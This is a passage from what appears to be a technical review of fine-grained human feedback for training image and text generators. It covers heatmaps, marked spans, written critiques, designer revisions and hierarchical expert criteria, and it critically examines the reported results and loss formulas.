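$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = k\,\rho_{\text{calibrated}}, \qquad 0 < k \le 1.$$

No correlation can exceed 1, so the measured correlation of 0.346 for match means that $k$ is at least 0.346. Without the constants, PickScore's correlation with plausibility would then be at most $0.010/0.346$, or about 0.03. But the constants may be related to the scores. If prompts about people tend to get high rewards from PickScore and also tend to produce malformed hands, these tendencies could cancel out an ability to recognise plausible images.

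*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by testing reward models on 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, where one image has a visible structural fault and the other doesn't. HPSv2, which adapts CLIP to people's choices as PickScore does, gave the image without the fault the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half. The test didn't include PickScore. ImageReward also learned from comparisons, so comparisons can teach a reward model something about faults, but the HPSv2 result suggests that they don't always.

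The comparison with PickScore is also uneven because PickScore wasn't trained on plausibility scores. CLIP reached 0.39 after training on 16,000 images with such scores. That result is evidence for separate scores but not for marked regions, because CLIP learned only from the scores. Liang and colleagues' model also learned from the marked regions and words, which may have contributed to the further rise from 0.39 to 0.69. But the two models also differ in design and earlier training, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the marks.

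Whole-image labels can achieve more than this. Hong and colleagues instructed a vision-language model to say whether an image contains unrealistic faults, and automatically refined the instruction on about 200 labelled images. The resulting reward, ArtifactReward, picked the faultless image in 80% of the 202 pairs, though it had the advantage of being tuned on similar images. When they added it to HPSv2 as a reward for training a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, the generator's realism score on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58. ArtifactReward did not show where the faults were.

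### Tuning Muse

Liang and colleagues tested whether the predictions could improve a generator by tuning Muse, a Google model that works differently from the Stable Diffusion models that made the images in RichHF-18K. Muse made eight images for each of 12,564 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers kept the image with the highest predicted plausibility if it passed a fixed threshold. They then trained Muse further on these images.

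Six annotators then compared the tuned and the original Muse on 100 new prompts, without knowing which model had made which image. They judged only plausibility:

| Tuned Muse was | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| Much better | 21.5% |
| Slightly better | 30.3% |
| About the same | 31.3% |
| Slightly worse | 12.7% |
| Much worse | 4.2% |

The tuned model was better in about 52% of judgements and worse in 17%. This is good evidence that tuning with a predicted plausibility score can make images more plausible, but the heatmaps and tagged words weren't used in the tuning. Liang and colleagues also didn't tune a second copy of Muse on images selected by another reward, such as PickScore, so the test doesn't show how the plausibility score compares with other rewards.

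Liang and colleagues used the heatmaps to repair finished images. The program turns the hottest areas of a heatmap into a mask, Muse repaints the masked areas several times, and the program keeps the version with the highest predicted plausibility. They show examples in which the repainted areas look better, but give no success rate. Repairing an image leaves the generator unchanged, so it will make the same mistakes again. Liang and colleagues left training on the heatmaps to future work.

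### Heatmaps as a training signal

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) took up that suggestion in *ImageDoctor*, a vision-language model with a small extra network that draws heatmaps. The model lists boxes around possible flaws, then writes out its reasoning, and finally gives four scores and two heatmaps. The training examples for the boxes came from the human marks in RichHF-18K. Another AI system, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the example reasoning from the human scores and the images with the marked regions circled.

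ImageDoctor's average correlation with the four human scores was 0.741. Liang and colleagues reported 0.586 for their model, though Guo and colleagues measured 0.638 when they ran the released version. The heatmaps improved much less, from 0.556 to 0.571 for implausible regions and from 0.212 to 0.225 for regions that don't match the prompt. Guo and colleagues attribute the low figure for mismatches to disagreement between annotators about which regions to mark.

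In one test, learning to mark regions with heatmaps didn't by itself make ImageDoctor's scores more accurate. A version trained to predict only the scores had an average correlation of 0.660, and training it to draw heatmaps as well changed this to 0.655. The correlation rose to 0.720 when the model also learned to list boxes and write out its reasoning. It was 0.714 without the boxes and 0.708 without the reasoning.

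The marks may still help with credit assignment. Guo and colleagues modified Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. Their DenseFlow-GRPO gives each pixel of an image its own reward. For the pixel at height $h$ and width $w$ of image $i$, this is

$$R_D^i(h,w) = R^i + R_P^i(h,w),$$

where $R^i$ is the reward for the whole image and $R_P^i$ a pixel reward based on the heatmaps. The method then standardises the rewards across the group as GRPO does, but separately at each position.

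Suppose a group contains only image B, with an overall reward of 0.8, and a duller image F, with 0.6. Ordinary GRPO gives every pixel of image B a credit of +1 and every pixel of image F −1. If the heatmap lowers the reward at image B's malformed hand by 0.5, image B has 0.3 at those pixels and image F has 0.6, so image B's credit becomes −1 there and stays +1 everywhere else. Training applies each pixel's credit to the probability of the denoising step at that pixel, so it can favour the jump and discourage the hand at the same time.

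Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards and scored the results with three automatic measures:

| Reward used in training | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| Liang and colleagues' scores | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
| ImageDoctor's scores | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor's scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

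The paper's claim of a 10% improvement over scalar rewards compares 1.100 with PickScore's 1.002, a difference that reflects both better scores and the heatmaps. The last two rows give the fair comparison for located feedback: adding the heatmaps raised the average ImageReward score by 0.071, or about 7%, and the other two measures also rose. On ImageReward and UnifiedReward, most of the improvement over the untrained generator came from the scores, while on CLIPScore most of it came with the heatmaps.

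No people judged the images, which is a serious weakness in a study of local flaws. In Hong and colleagues' test, ImageReward and UnifiedReward missed or misjudged many visible faults, so they are poor at checking whether malformed hands have become rarer. These errors may also explain why Liang and colleagues' scores did worse than PickScore as a reward, although they predict human plausibility scores far better. Guo and colleagues show a few images in which the heatmaps appear to have removed local faults, but don't count such faults. They also didn't train with misplaced heatmaps, which would have shown whether the gain depended on marking the right places.

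### Matching regions across images

In the example above, image F might show only sky where image B has a malformed hand. DenseFlow-GRPO would then give that patch of sky a credit of +1 because it beats the hand. In *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to pixel-level feedback in general because the same position can show different things in different images.

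Hu and colleagues' own method deals with lettering inside images, where each word of the requested text is a natural unit. A model called TextDART finds and transcribes every piece of text in an image without seeing the prompt, and marks malformed letters. The program then matches each piece to the requested text and rewards it for correct wording and well-formed letters. If a prompt asks for a poster with a title and a subtitle, one image might have a perfect title and a garbled subtitle, and another the reverse. The two posters might get the same overall score, but Hu and colleagues compare title with title and subtitle with subtitle, wherever they appear in the image, and assign credit to the corresponding regions.

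Early in denoising, the positions of the words are not yet settled, so a regional reward could apply to the wrong part of the image. Hu and colleagues therefore start with a reward for the image's text as a whole and shift towards regional rewards as the noise decreases.

*CAST* (2026) applies a similar idea to the content of the prompt. It splits the prompt into parts that a program can check, works out credit for each part separately, and uses the network's attention (a measure of how strongly each image region is linked to each word) to find the matching region. On the hardest prompts of the GenEval 2 benchmark, it improved how well images matched the prompt far more than Flow-GRPO did with the same budget. In the river example, the jump could be one of those parts, but the hand could not, because the prompt doesn't mention it. Implausible details can appear anywhere, so finding them still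 requires human marks or a detector trained on other examples.

Other researchers redistribute an existing scalar reward across the image without collecting marks. *STAR* (2026) does this with attention, and *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) measures how sensitive the reward is to small changes in each region. Both methods save annotation work, but neither adds a new judgement. If the reward model can't detect a malformed hand, its sensitivity to changes in the hand won't show what is wrong. Hu and colleagues also point out that spreading one reward over an image changes only the strength of the credit, so it can't reward one region while penalising another.

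Researchers can also create the flaws themselves. *The Preference is in the Details* damages high-quality images in controlled ways, which produces pairs with known differences and requires no annotation. It reports gains on automatic measures. The method depends on the artificial damage resembling the mistakes that generators make.

### Marked passages in text

Feedback that marks where a flaw is can be used more easily with language models, because they write from beginning to end and training can attach a reward to the sentence it applies to. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach with two experiments. One of them used no new human feedback but isolated credit assignment unusually well.

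In that experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to avoid toxic text. They used the same toxicity detector to compute either a single reward at the end of the text or a reward after each sentence, equal to the change that sentence made to the detector's toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in where the reward falls. The researchers sampled four texts for each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one. Averaged across prompts, this was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The model trained on sentence rewards also improved faster and wrote more fluently.

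The other experiment was on answering factual questions with the help of reference passages. Annotators marked three types of error in the answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; claims that were wrong or that the passages didn't support; and missing information. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence or clause contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one reward model to judge each clause for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another to judge each sentence for factual errors, and a third to judge the whole answer for missing information.

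They illustrate the rewards with an answer about boiling water at high altitude. An opening sentence that is relevant but false receives +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy. The next sentence is relevant and true, so it receives +0.3 and +0.5. A single reward model gives the whole answer −0.35, and the language model has to learn by trial and error which sentence was at fault.

Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators then compared a model trained on the marks with one trained on pairwise choices, using 200 test questions. They found the first model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Its answers also contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text. On overall quality, annotators preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, and called the rest a tie.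 With 200 questions, a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. Unlike the choices, the marks recorded both the type of error and its location, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

### Rewriting the passages people dislike

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) use marks to produce better text rather than to compute numerical rewards. Annotators read two responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, to a difficult question about a document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better response. On average, they marked 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked passages per response.

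The same language model then used the annotator's feedback to rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, producing a complete response at every step. A response with four disliked passages therefore gives five versions, including the original, which form four pairs of consecutive versions. In each pair, the later version counts as the chosen output and the earlier one as the rejected output. The 277 annotated responses yielded 1,303 such pairs.

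The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, against 419 seconds for choosing the better response alone. The difference is surprisingly small, because annotators would have had to highlight about ten passages and tick about 40 reasons in those 36 extra seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing already requires careful reading and silent reasoning, so writing the reasons down adds little work. If so, the extra steps would add more time on images, which people can compare at a glance.

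The researchers trained the model on several kinds of pairs. Four people then compared responses to 40 new prompts, making 263 comparisons in total, which the researchers converted to Elo ratings. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo | 95% interval for the difference from the best |
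|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Final rewrites only, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| First rewritten passage only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original response and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Sample of single steps | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All single steps | 1,303 | 1634 | – |

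The lead of 169 points over training on choices corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The interval is wide, though, from 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81%. GPT-4, judging more prompts, gave a lead of 253 points with a much narrower interval.

When all the annotators judged the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which response was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement), but their agreement on the exact passages to mark and the reasons for marking them was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that nobody had to mark every fault, so an annotator might well have accepted marks that only someone else made. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, which they could easily have done by asking annotators to accept or reject each other's marks.

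### The marks and the rewriting

The higher rating could come from the human marks or from the rewriting itself. A choice between two responses can only favour text the model has already written, whereas rewriting gives the model a second attempt, with its first response and the source document as input. That attempt might be better even without human help. CH-Wang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by having the model rewrite its responses with an instruction to improve them but no marks, or with marks taken from a different response. They tried neither, though they mention AI-generated marks as a possible next step. If rewriting without marks also reached a rating of about 1600, the annotators' marks would have contributed very little.

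Another, smaller flaw in the comparison is that every model trained on rewrites had first learned to imitate the final rewrites, while the model trained on choices had not. This probably matters little, since imitation alone left the rating at 1377, slightly below the original model's.

The other rows of the table show which parts of the method were unnecessary. Using 277 single steps instead of all 1,303 lowered the score by only 14 points, so the number of pairs wasn't decisive. Training on the original and the final rewrite, which differ in many places, gave a score of 1612, compared with 1620 for the sample of single steps, each of which changes one passage. That 8-point difference is far too small to detect with 263 comparisons. If credit assignment within the response were the main difficulty, isolating one change per pair ought to help, but this experiment found no clear sign that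 it did.

Any benefit of the marks must then have come mostly from guiding the rewriting, by directing the model to the weak passages and away from the good ones. Any such benefit can't be credited to the marks' location alone, because the model also received the reasons the annotators had ticked.

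## Written critiques and corrections

CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators ticked reasons from a list the researchers had written in advance. Annotators can also give a *critique*, which describes in their own words what is wrong with an output, or a *correction*, which is a version of the output changed to fix the fault. A *demonstration* is a good output that a person makes from scratch.

A critique of image B in the river example might read: "His right hand has six fingers, and the splash has started before he reaches the water." The correction would be image B with the hand redrawn and the splash removed. For a demonstration, the annotator might photograph someone jumping into a river, without using image B. A comment such as "remove the splash" is still a critique, because someone else has to make the change.

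Written critiques can describe faults that nobody anticipated. For example, none of the scales described so far covers a splash that comes too early, which would at most lower a general plausibility score. Critiques can also express conditions and relations, such as that the dim light would suit a night scene but clashes with the blue sky, and they can suggest a fix.

A critique can't train a generator directly, because training losses need numbers, pairs or examples to imitate. The sentence about the splash doesn't specify which pixels are wrong, or whether the splash matters more than the hand. It's also unclear whether the annotator liked the rest of the picture or just stopped writing. A person, or more often a language model, has to settle these questions. The model can revise the output, turn the critique into rewards for parts of the output, or pass the critique to the generator as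 extra input.

### Training on the revision

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version of the revision method for summaries of Reddit posts. Its dataset, SLF5K, has 5,000 training examples. For each post, the same annotator chose between two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of another summary, and wrote an ideal summary.

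FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions, used each critique to write five revisions of the summary. The same model then estimated how well each revision dealt with the critique, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the best one. People compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones:

| Source of the summaries | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| FeedME, which wrote the original summaries | 22.5% |
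| GPT-3 trained on the original summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, keeping the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Revisions beat demonstrations by about one standard error, so the difference could be chance. The last row comes from a separate evaluation and uses a reward model trained on the annotators' choices. Picking the best of 64 FeedME summaries with that reward model, without any critiques, also beat every model trained only on summaries. Choices therefore helped more than critiques here, but using them this way required generating 64 summaries for every post.

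Unlike CH-Wang and colleagues, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model could improve its responses equally well without human help. People preferred FeedME's revised summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a critique, and 63.9% of the time when it had one. About two thirds of the gain over an even 50% therefore came from rewriting alone, and the remaining 4.5 points are within about 1.6 standard errors of zero. The critiques did affect what the model changed. Revisions fixed the main fault in 49.6% of cases with a critique and 30.8% without one. Picking the best of five revisions raised the rate with a critique to 57.4%.

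This method requires a model that can follow instructions. In a simple test, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove specified offensive words from a sentence. The largest model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Newer models are much better at this, but some critiques are still too vague for a model to act on.

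### Comments, sketches and revisions from designers

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, compared several formats using the work of 21 professional designers, who had between 2 and more than 30 years of experience. The team, at Apple, used the language model Qwen2.5-Coder to write code for web pages from short descriptions, and an automatic scorer to remove the worst pages. Each designer then spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks, in random order:

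- choosing the better of two screens, which the study calls ranking;
- writing a list of comments on one screen;
- sketching, which meant drawing boxes or points on a screen and attaching a comment to each;
- revising a screen directly in design software.

The researchers turned all of this feedback into preference pairs. For comments, a language model rewrote the page's code to carry them out, and the new page counted as better than the original. They did the same for sketches, but also gave the model the piece of code that best matched each box. A designer's revision also counted as better than the original, with no model involved.

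Six members of the research team then judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which screen was supposed to be better. They made 695 judgements and agreed with the designers' feedback 61.7% of the time overall. The times in the table are calculated from the number of annotations and the length of the sessions.

| Format | Annotations | Average time | Agreement | Generator after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
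| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 s | 49.2% | Worst of all six tested |
| Comments | 152 | 87 s | 57.3% | No improvement |
| Sketches | 181 | 73 s | 63.6% | Best of all six tested |
| Revisions | 64 | 207 s | 76.1% | Better than the original |

The agreement figures reflect how the pairs were made as well as how reliable the designers were. A ranking pair contains two different pages that had both passed the automatic filter, so they were often close in quality. A revision pair contains one page before and after a professional tried to improve it. People would probably agree more often about revision pairs even if designers were equally careful in both tasks.

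To train the generators, Wu and colleagues first trained a separate reward model on each format. They added pairs labelled by the automatic scorer because the designers had seen few bad pages. Each reward model scored new pages from Qwen2.5-Coder, and the generator was trained to favour the highest-scoring page for each description over a random one. The comparison also included the generator without this training and one trained with the automatic scorer alone.

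The six researchers also judged these generators in 405 blind comparisons, about 27 for each pair of generators. This is a small number, and the researchers' own agreement with the training pairs had served as the measure of data quality, so they would naturally favour generators trained on pairs they agreed with. Generators trained on sketches still did better than those trained on revisions, even though the researchers had agreed less with the sketch pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that having nearly three times as many sketches made up for the noisier labels.

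Comments alone didn't help, although they were longer than the notes attached to sketches, averaging 87 characters against 42. Comments tended to be general, such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy", while the notes were more often instructions, such as "make this text larger". A language model can follow instructions like these more easily, so some of the designers' knowledge was probably lost when the model acted on their comments. The researchers didn't test how well the model improved pages when given no comments, so the effect of the designers' words on the rewritten pages is unknown.

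The reward model trained on 181 sketches also improved two other generators, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and the newer Qwen3-Coder. The judges preferred the tuned Qwen3-Coder to GPT-5, then a leading commercial model. But even without tuning, Qwen3-Coder clearly beat the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, so switching to the newer generator helped more than the designers' feedback did.

### Turning a critique into rewards

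A revision can change many parts of an output at once. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, instead use critiques to reward or penalise particular passages, as in the located feedback of the previous section. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads a response and reasons about its quality. It then writes a critique and lists good and poor passages. Each passage must be an exact quotation that the critique supports.
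2. A program gives a reward $\delta_t$ to each token (a word or part of a word). The reward is +1 in a good passage, −1 in a poor one and 0 elsewhere.
3. A smaller language model learns to write the same kind of critique and lists for new responses. This is the reward model.
4. The generator writes responses, the reward model judges them, and training adjusts the probability of each token according to its reward.

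The basic update for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the generator's parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. A reward of +1 moves the parameters in that direction, and −1 moves them the opposite way. In practice, Wang and colleagues also count the rewards of later tokens, giving less weight to more distant ones, and add a KL penalty. They use PPO, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, limits the size of each update. Despite the name Text2Grad, no gradient passes through the critique, which affects the generator only through the passages it leads the model to mark.

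This conversion can lose the point of a critique. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critique faults a summary for omitting a writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. A missing sentence has no tokens to penalise, and the phrases "first time author" and "finding a good editor" are marked as poor instead. Training would make those phrases less likely, but wouldn't directly teach the generator to mention the worry.

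The researchers tested the method on SLF5K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ROUGE-L measures how much of a summary's wording appears in the same order in the human-written summary.

| Training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.195 |
| A reward for every token | 0.196 |
| Scheurer and colleagues' revision method | 0.259 |
| PPO with a scalar reward | 0.262 |
| Text2Grad, passages marked without written reasoning | 0.275 |
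| Text2Grad, human critiques | 0.286 |
| Text2Grad, GPT-4o critiques | 0.291 |

GPT-4o's critiques did slightly better than the human ones, by 0.005, with no margin of error given. The comparison also favours GPT-4o, which was told to list good and poor passages for this purpose. The human annotators had described only one fault in each summary, in free text, so the result also depends on how well the program matched their critiques to passages. This suggests that model-written critiques were about as useful as human ones on this task and by this measure. On SLF5K, people checked 100 of the reward model's critiques and marked passages and accepted 86%, but GPT-4 judged which method's summaries were better.

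Writing out the reasoning before marking passages made a larger difference. On code generation tests, Text2Grad solved an average of 66.1% of problems with the reasoning and 59.2% without it. Ordinary PPO solved 62.5%, so marked passages alone were no better than a scalar reward for code. The reasoning may have helped GPT-4o mark the right passages. If so, critiques can be useful even when the generator never receives them.

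### Giving the critique to an image generator

Image generators can use a critique without converting it into rewards, because they already take text as input. *PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the image generator unchanged and trains a vision-language model to improve prompts. Given an image, the model describes its faults, scores it and rewrites the prompt. For image A, the new prompt might specify that the man is in the air above the water, with both feet off the bank.

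With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, users' original prompts averaged an ImageReward score of 0.989. The average rose to 1.218 when the trained model rewrote the prompts without looking at an image, and to 1.285 when it examined an image first. Most of the gain therefore didn't require a critique of the particular image, although images had guided the model's training.

Rewriting a prompt improves only that request, whereas *UniEvo-VL* (2026) uses critiques to change the generator itself. One model criticises an image's match with the prompt, the text it contains and its visual quality, and another revises the prompt to address the criticisms. The generator then learns to imitate a "teacher" that receives the revised prompt. The models' instructions include a preference for natural lighting and moderate contrast in suitable photographic scenes, so the critiques partly reflect the developers'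 taste.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, go further and have one model make, check and correct its own images. They built their system on Janus-Pro-7B, which can both read and generate images. It works in six steps:

1. It makes an image from the prompt.
2. It reduces the prompt to details that it can check, leaving out words such as "beautiful".
3. It splits these details into small requirements, such as an object, a colour or a number.
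4. For each requirement, it writes what the image shows and answers yes or no.
5. It writes instructions for correcting every requirement that received a no.
6. It edits the image and returns to the second step, until every answer is yes or it reaches a limit.

For the river prompt, the requirements might be a man, a river, and the man jumping into it. FiRe could find that the man in image A is standing and write the instruction "make the man leap from the bank into the river". Image B meets all three requirements, so FiRe would miss its malformed hand, like CAST in the previous section.

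Kim and colleagues first trained the model on examples of the whole procedure, then used a version of GRPO that rewards each step separately. On GenEval++, an automatic test that uses prompts with difficult combinations of objects, colours, numbers and positions, Janus-Pro-7B scored 0.246. After the longest training run, FiRe scored 0.591 with its initial images, 0.684 after one round of correction and 0.686 after two. Training improved the initial images much more than written feedback improved them afterwards.

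Evidence is mixed on whether checking small requirements separately improves the corrections. Before reinforcement learning, two rounds of correction raised the score from 0.35 to 0.44. A version that judged the whole prompt at once went from 0.30 to 0.41, a slightly larger gain from a lower start. In another test, removing both the yes/no questions and the step that splits the prompt into requirements reduced the gain from 0.092 to 0.070.

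Models, not people, wrote the feedback in FiRe. For the training examples, a Qwen vision-language model checked the images, and a Qwen text model turned its answers into instructions. Once trained, FiRe writes its own instructions. These results are therefore evidence that written feedback can help correct images, but not that human critiques add anything to model-written feedback.

### Cost, variation and rationalisation

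Critiques take longer to collect than choices. In the designer study, commenting on one screen took seven times as long as choosing between two, and revising a screen took 17 times as long. The difference was much smaller in CH-Wang and colleagues' study of long responses. SLF5K cost $40,000, including the choices, the demonstrations and the human evaluations. Wang and colleagues paid $7.99 for GPT-4o to annotate the same dataset. These sums don't cover the same work, but the gap is large enough that human critiques need to contain something model-written ones lack to justify their price.

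Critiques also vary between writers, which can make a training method fail. In earlier work, Scheurer and colleagues wrote the critiques themselves and used a program to pick the revision closest in meaning to each critique. When many hired annotators wrote the critiques instead, the program's picks beat random revisions only 48.3% of the time, no better than chance, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of the writing. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work in which designers disagreed with many critiques, including some by other designers.

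Differences between designers do less harm to corrections than to pairwise choices. If the total price is hard to find on a checkout page, one designer might highlight it in colour and another might move it away from the other text. Wu and colleagues point out that both versions can be better than the original, so both give valid training pairs. But if two designers choose different winners from a pair of flawed pages, their labels contradict each other.

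Another objection is that annotators may not know why they prefer an output. Someone might choose image A because it is beautiful but, when asked for a reason, mention the malformed hand in image B because it is easy to point out. Psychologists have observed something similar in experiments on *choice blindness*. The experimenter secretly swaps the options after a choice, and many people then give reasons for choosing an option they didn't choose. A reward model trained on such explanations could penalise malformed hands too heavily and undervalue beauty.

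None of these studies of generated outputs measured how often this happens. In SLF5K, annotators critiqued a different summary from the two they compared. The designers who wrote comments weren't choosing between screens, so they had no choice to justify, though they could still have misjudged what bothered them. A direct test would be to repair only the fault the annotator named and then repeat the comparison. If the annotator still chose image A after someone had fixed the hand in image B, the hand was not the deciding reason.

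The designer study comes closest to this test. When a language model revised screens to follow the designers' comments, the researchers preferred the new screen only 57.3% of the time, either because the comments named the wrong faults or because the model applied them badly. They preferred the designers' own revisions 76.1% of the time, so the designers could often improve a screen, whether or not they could explain how. A false explanation of a choice may do little harm if training uses it only to revise the output. For example, the six-fingered hand in image B is worth fixing even if it did not affect the annotator's choice of image A.

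## Trees of expert criteria and rubrics

Experts can reduce the variation between written critiques by agreeing beforehand on the merits and faults that a judge may record. *Hierarchical criteria* arrange these in trees. The root of each tree is a broad quality such as composition, the branches divide it into narrower qualities, and each leaf is a single attribute.

A flat list of aspects, such as the four scores in RichHF-18K, applies to every image in the same way. With a tree, the judge follows only the branches that fit the output and skips all other criteria. VisionReward allowed this for one question, which annotators could answer with "no hands".

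Meng and colleagues worked with painting experts to build a tree of criteria for paintings. Its composition branch includes composition category, visual balance and visual rhythm. Composition category divides into symmetry, asymmetry and geometry, and circular composition is a leaf under geometry. If a painter has arranged the figures in a circle, the expert records circular composition as a merit. If the circle is closed and unbroken, the expert also records a fault. That fault applies only to paintings with a circular composition, and not, for example, to a landscape built on a triangle.

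Meng and colleagues evaluate images by counting only their faults. A score of 3 out of 5 for composition could describe a painting with both merits and faults, or one with neither. Adding up merits wouldn't work either, because some exclude each other. A painting can't be built on both an upward triangle and a circle, so having more merits doesn't make it better.

A flat list of every leaf could record the same information if the judge could answer "does not apply". The tree mainly saves effort, since a judge who sees no geometric composition can skip everything below that branch.

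### How Complex Preference Optimization works

Meng and colleagues' Complex Preference Optimization (CPO) trains diffusion models on such labels. Their tree has five levels, from seven root dimensions to 246 pairs of merits and faults. The root dimensions are composition, colour, light and shadow, brushwork and texture, shape and form, perspective and space, and edges.

The experts helped write the criteria but didn't label the training data. An AI agent built on their criteria chose the relevant leaves for 10,277 publicly available paintings. Each painting then had a prompt $y$ describing its content, a set of merits $A_{pos}$ and a set of faults $A_{neg}$.

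Meng and colleagues first tuned an auxiliary diffusion model on the paintings with the ordinary denoising loss, adding the merits and faults to the prompt. This model can then estimate the noise in a painting with added noise under different descriptions, such as one with only the merits or one with both merits and faults.

CPO combines these estimates into two targets for the same noisy painting $x_t$. Write $\epsilon_1(\cdot)$ for the auxiliary model's estimate under a given description, $\varnothing$ for no text, and $g$ for a guidance strength above 1. The winner and loser targets are

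$$z^w = (1-g)\,\epsilon_1(A_{neg}) + g\,\epsilon_1(y, A_{pos}),$$

$$z^l = (1-g)\,\epsilon_1(\varnothing) + g\,\epsilon_1(y, A_{pos}, A_{neg}).$$

As in classifier-free guidance, each formula starts from one estimate and moves past another. The winner target moves away from the faults and towards the prompt and merits. The loser target moves towards the full description, which includes the merits as well as the faults because a label such as "unbroken circle" means little without the information that the painting has a circle.

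Suppose the auxiliary model's estimates for one pixel are 0.30 with no text, 0.20 with the faults alone, 0.50 with the prompt and merits, and 0.42 with all three. With $g=2$, the winner target is $2\times0.50-0.20=0.80$ and the loser target is $2\times0.42-0.30=0.54$.

The final model receives only the content prompt, so users don't have to list merits. Its loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's:

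$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(-\beta T\omega(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)\big)\right], \qquad \Delta^{*} = \lVert z^{*}-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 - \lVert z^{*}-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

Unlike Diffusion-DPO, CPO needs only one image, because its two targets stand in for the noise in a better and a worse version of that image.

Meng and colleagues found this loss unstable, and the algebra suggests why. Both targets apply to the same noisy image, so the squares of the model's own prediction cancel:

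$$\lVert z^w-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2-\lVert z^l-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 = \lVert z^w\rVert^2-\lVert z^l\rVert^2-2\,\epsilon_\theta\cdot(z^w-z^l).$$

The model can therefore keep lowering the loss by moving its prediction in the direction $z^w-z^l$, even past the winner target. In the example, a prediction of 0.90 has a lower loss than a prediction of 0.80, the target value.

Meng and colleagues explain the instability as a growing push away from the loser target and a shrinking pull towards the winner target. Their stabilised version keeps the direction of the push but gives it the same strength as the pull. It replaces the loser term with the squared distance to a moving target:

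$$z^{l\text{-}tgt} = \epsilon_\theta + \frac{\epsilon_\theta-z^l}{\lVert\epsilon_\theta-z^l\rVert}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta-z^w\rVert.$$

The program treats this target as fixed while it computes an update. If the prediction is 0.60, it lies 0.20 below the winner target, so the moving target is $0.60+0.20=0.80$. Both terms then raise the prediction with equal strength, and both stop when it reaches 0.80.

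The formulas also reveal what the unstabilised loss can teach. With $g=2$ for both targets, the direction of training is

$$z^w-z^l = -2\big[\epsilon_1(y,A_{pos},A_{neg})-\epsilon_1(y,A_{pos})\big]-\big[\epsilon_1(A_{neg})-\epsilon_1(\varnothing)\big].$$

Each bracket is the change the fault labels make to the estimate. The merits serve only as context, so this loss trains the generator to avoid faults but not to produce merits. The stabilised loss trains it to do both, because it also pulls the prediction towards the winner target.

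CPO therefore depends on how well the auxiliary model has learned the fault labels, and a check by Meng and colleagues suggests that it hardly learned them. They generated images with the merits always in the prompt and measured the overlap between the listed faults and the faults in the image, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The overlap was 0.393 when they told the model to avoid the faults, 0.398 when they didn't mention them and 0.425 when they asked for them. If the model had learned the labels well, it should have produced far more of the faults when asked for them.

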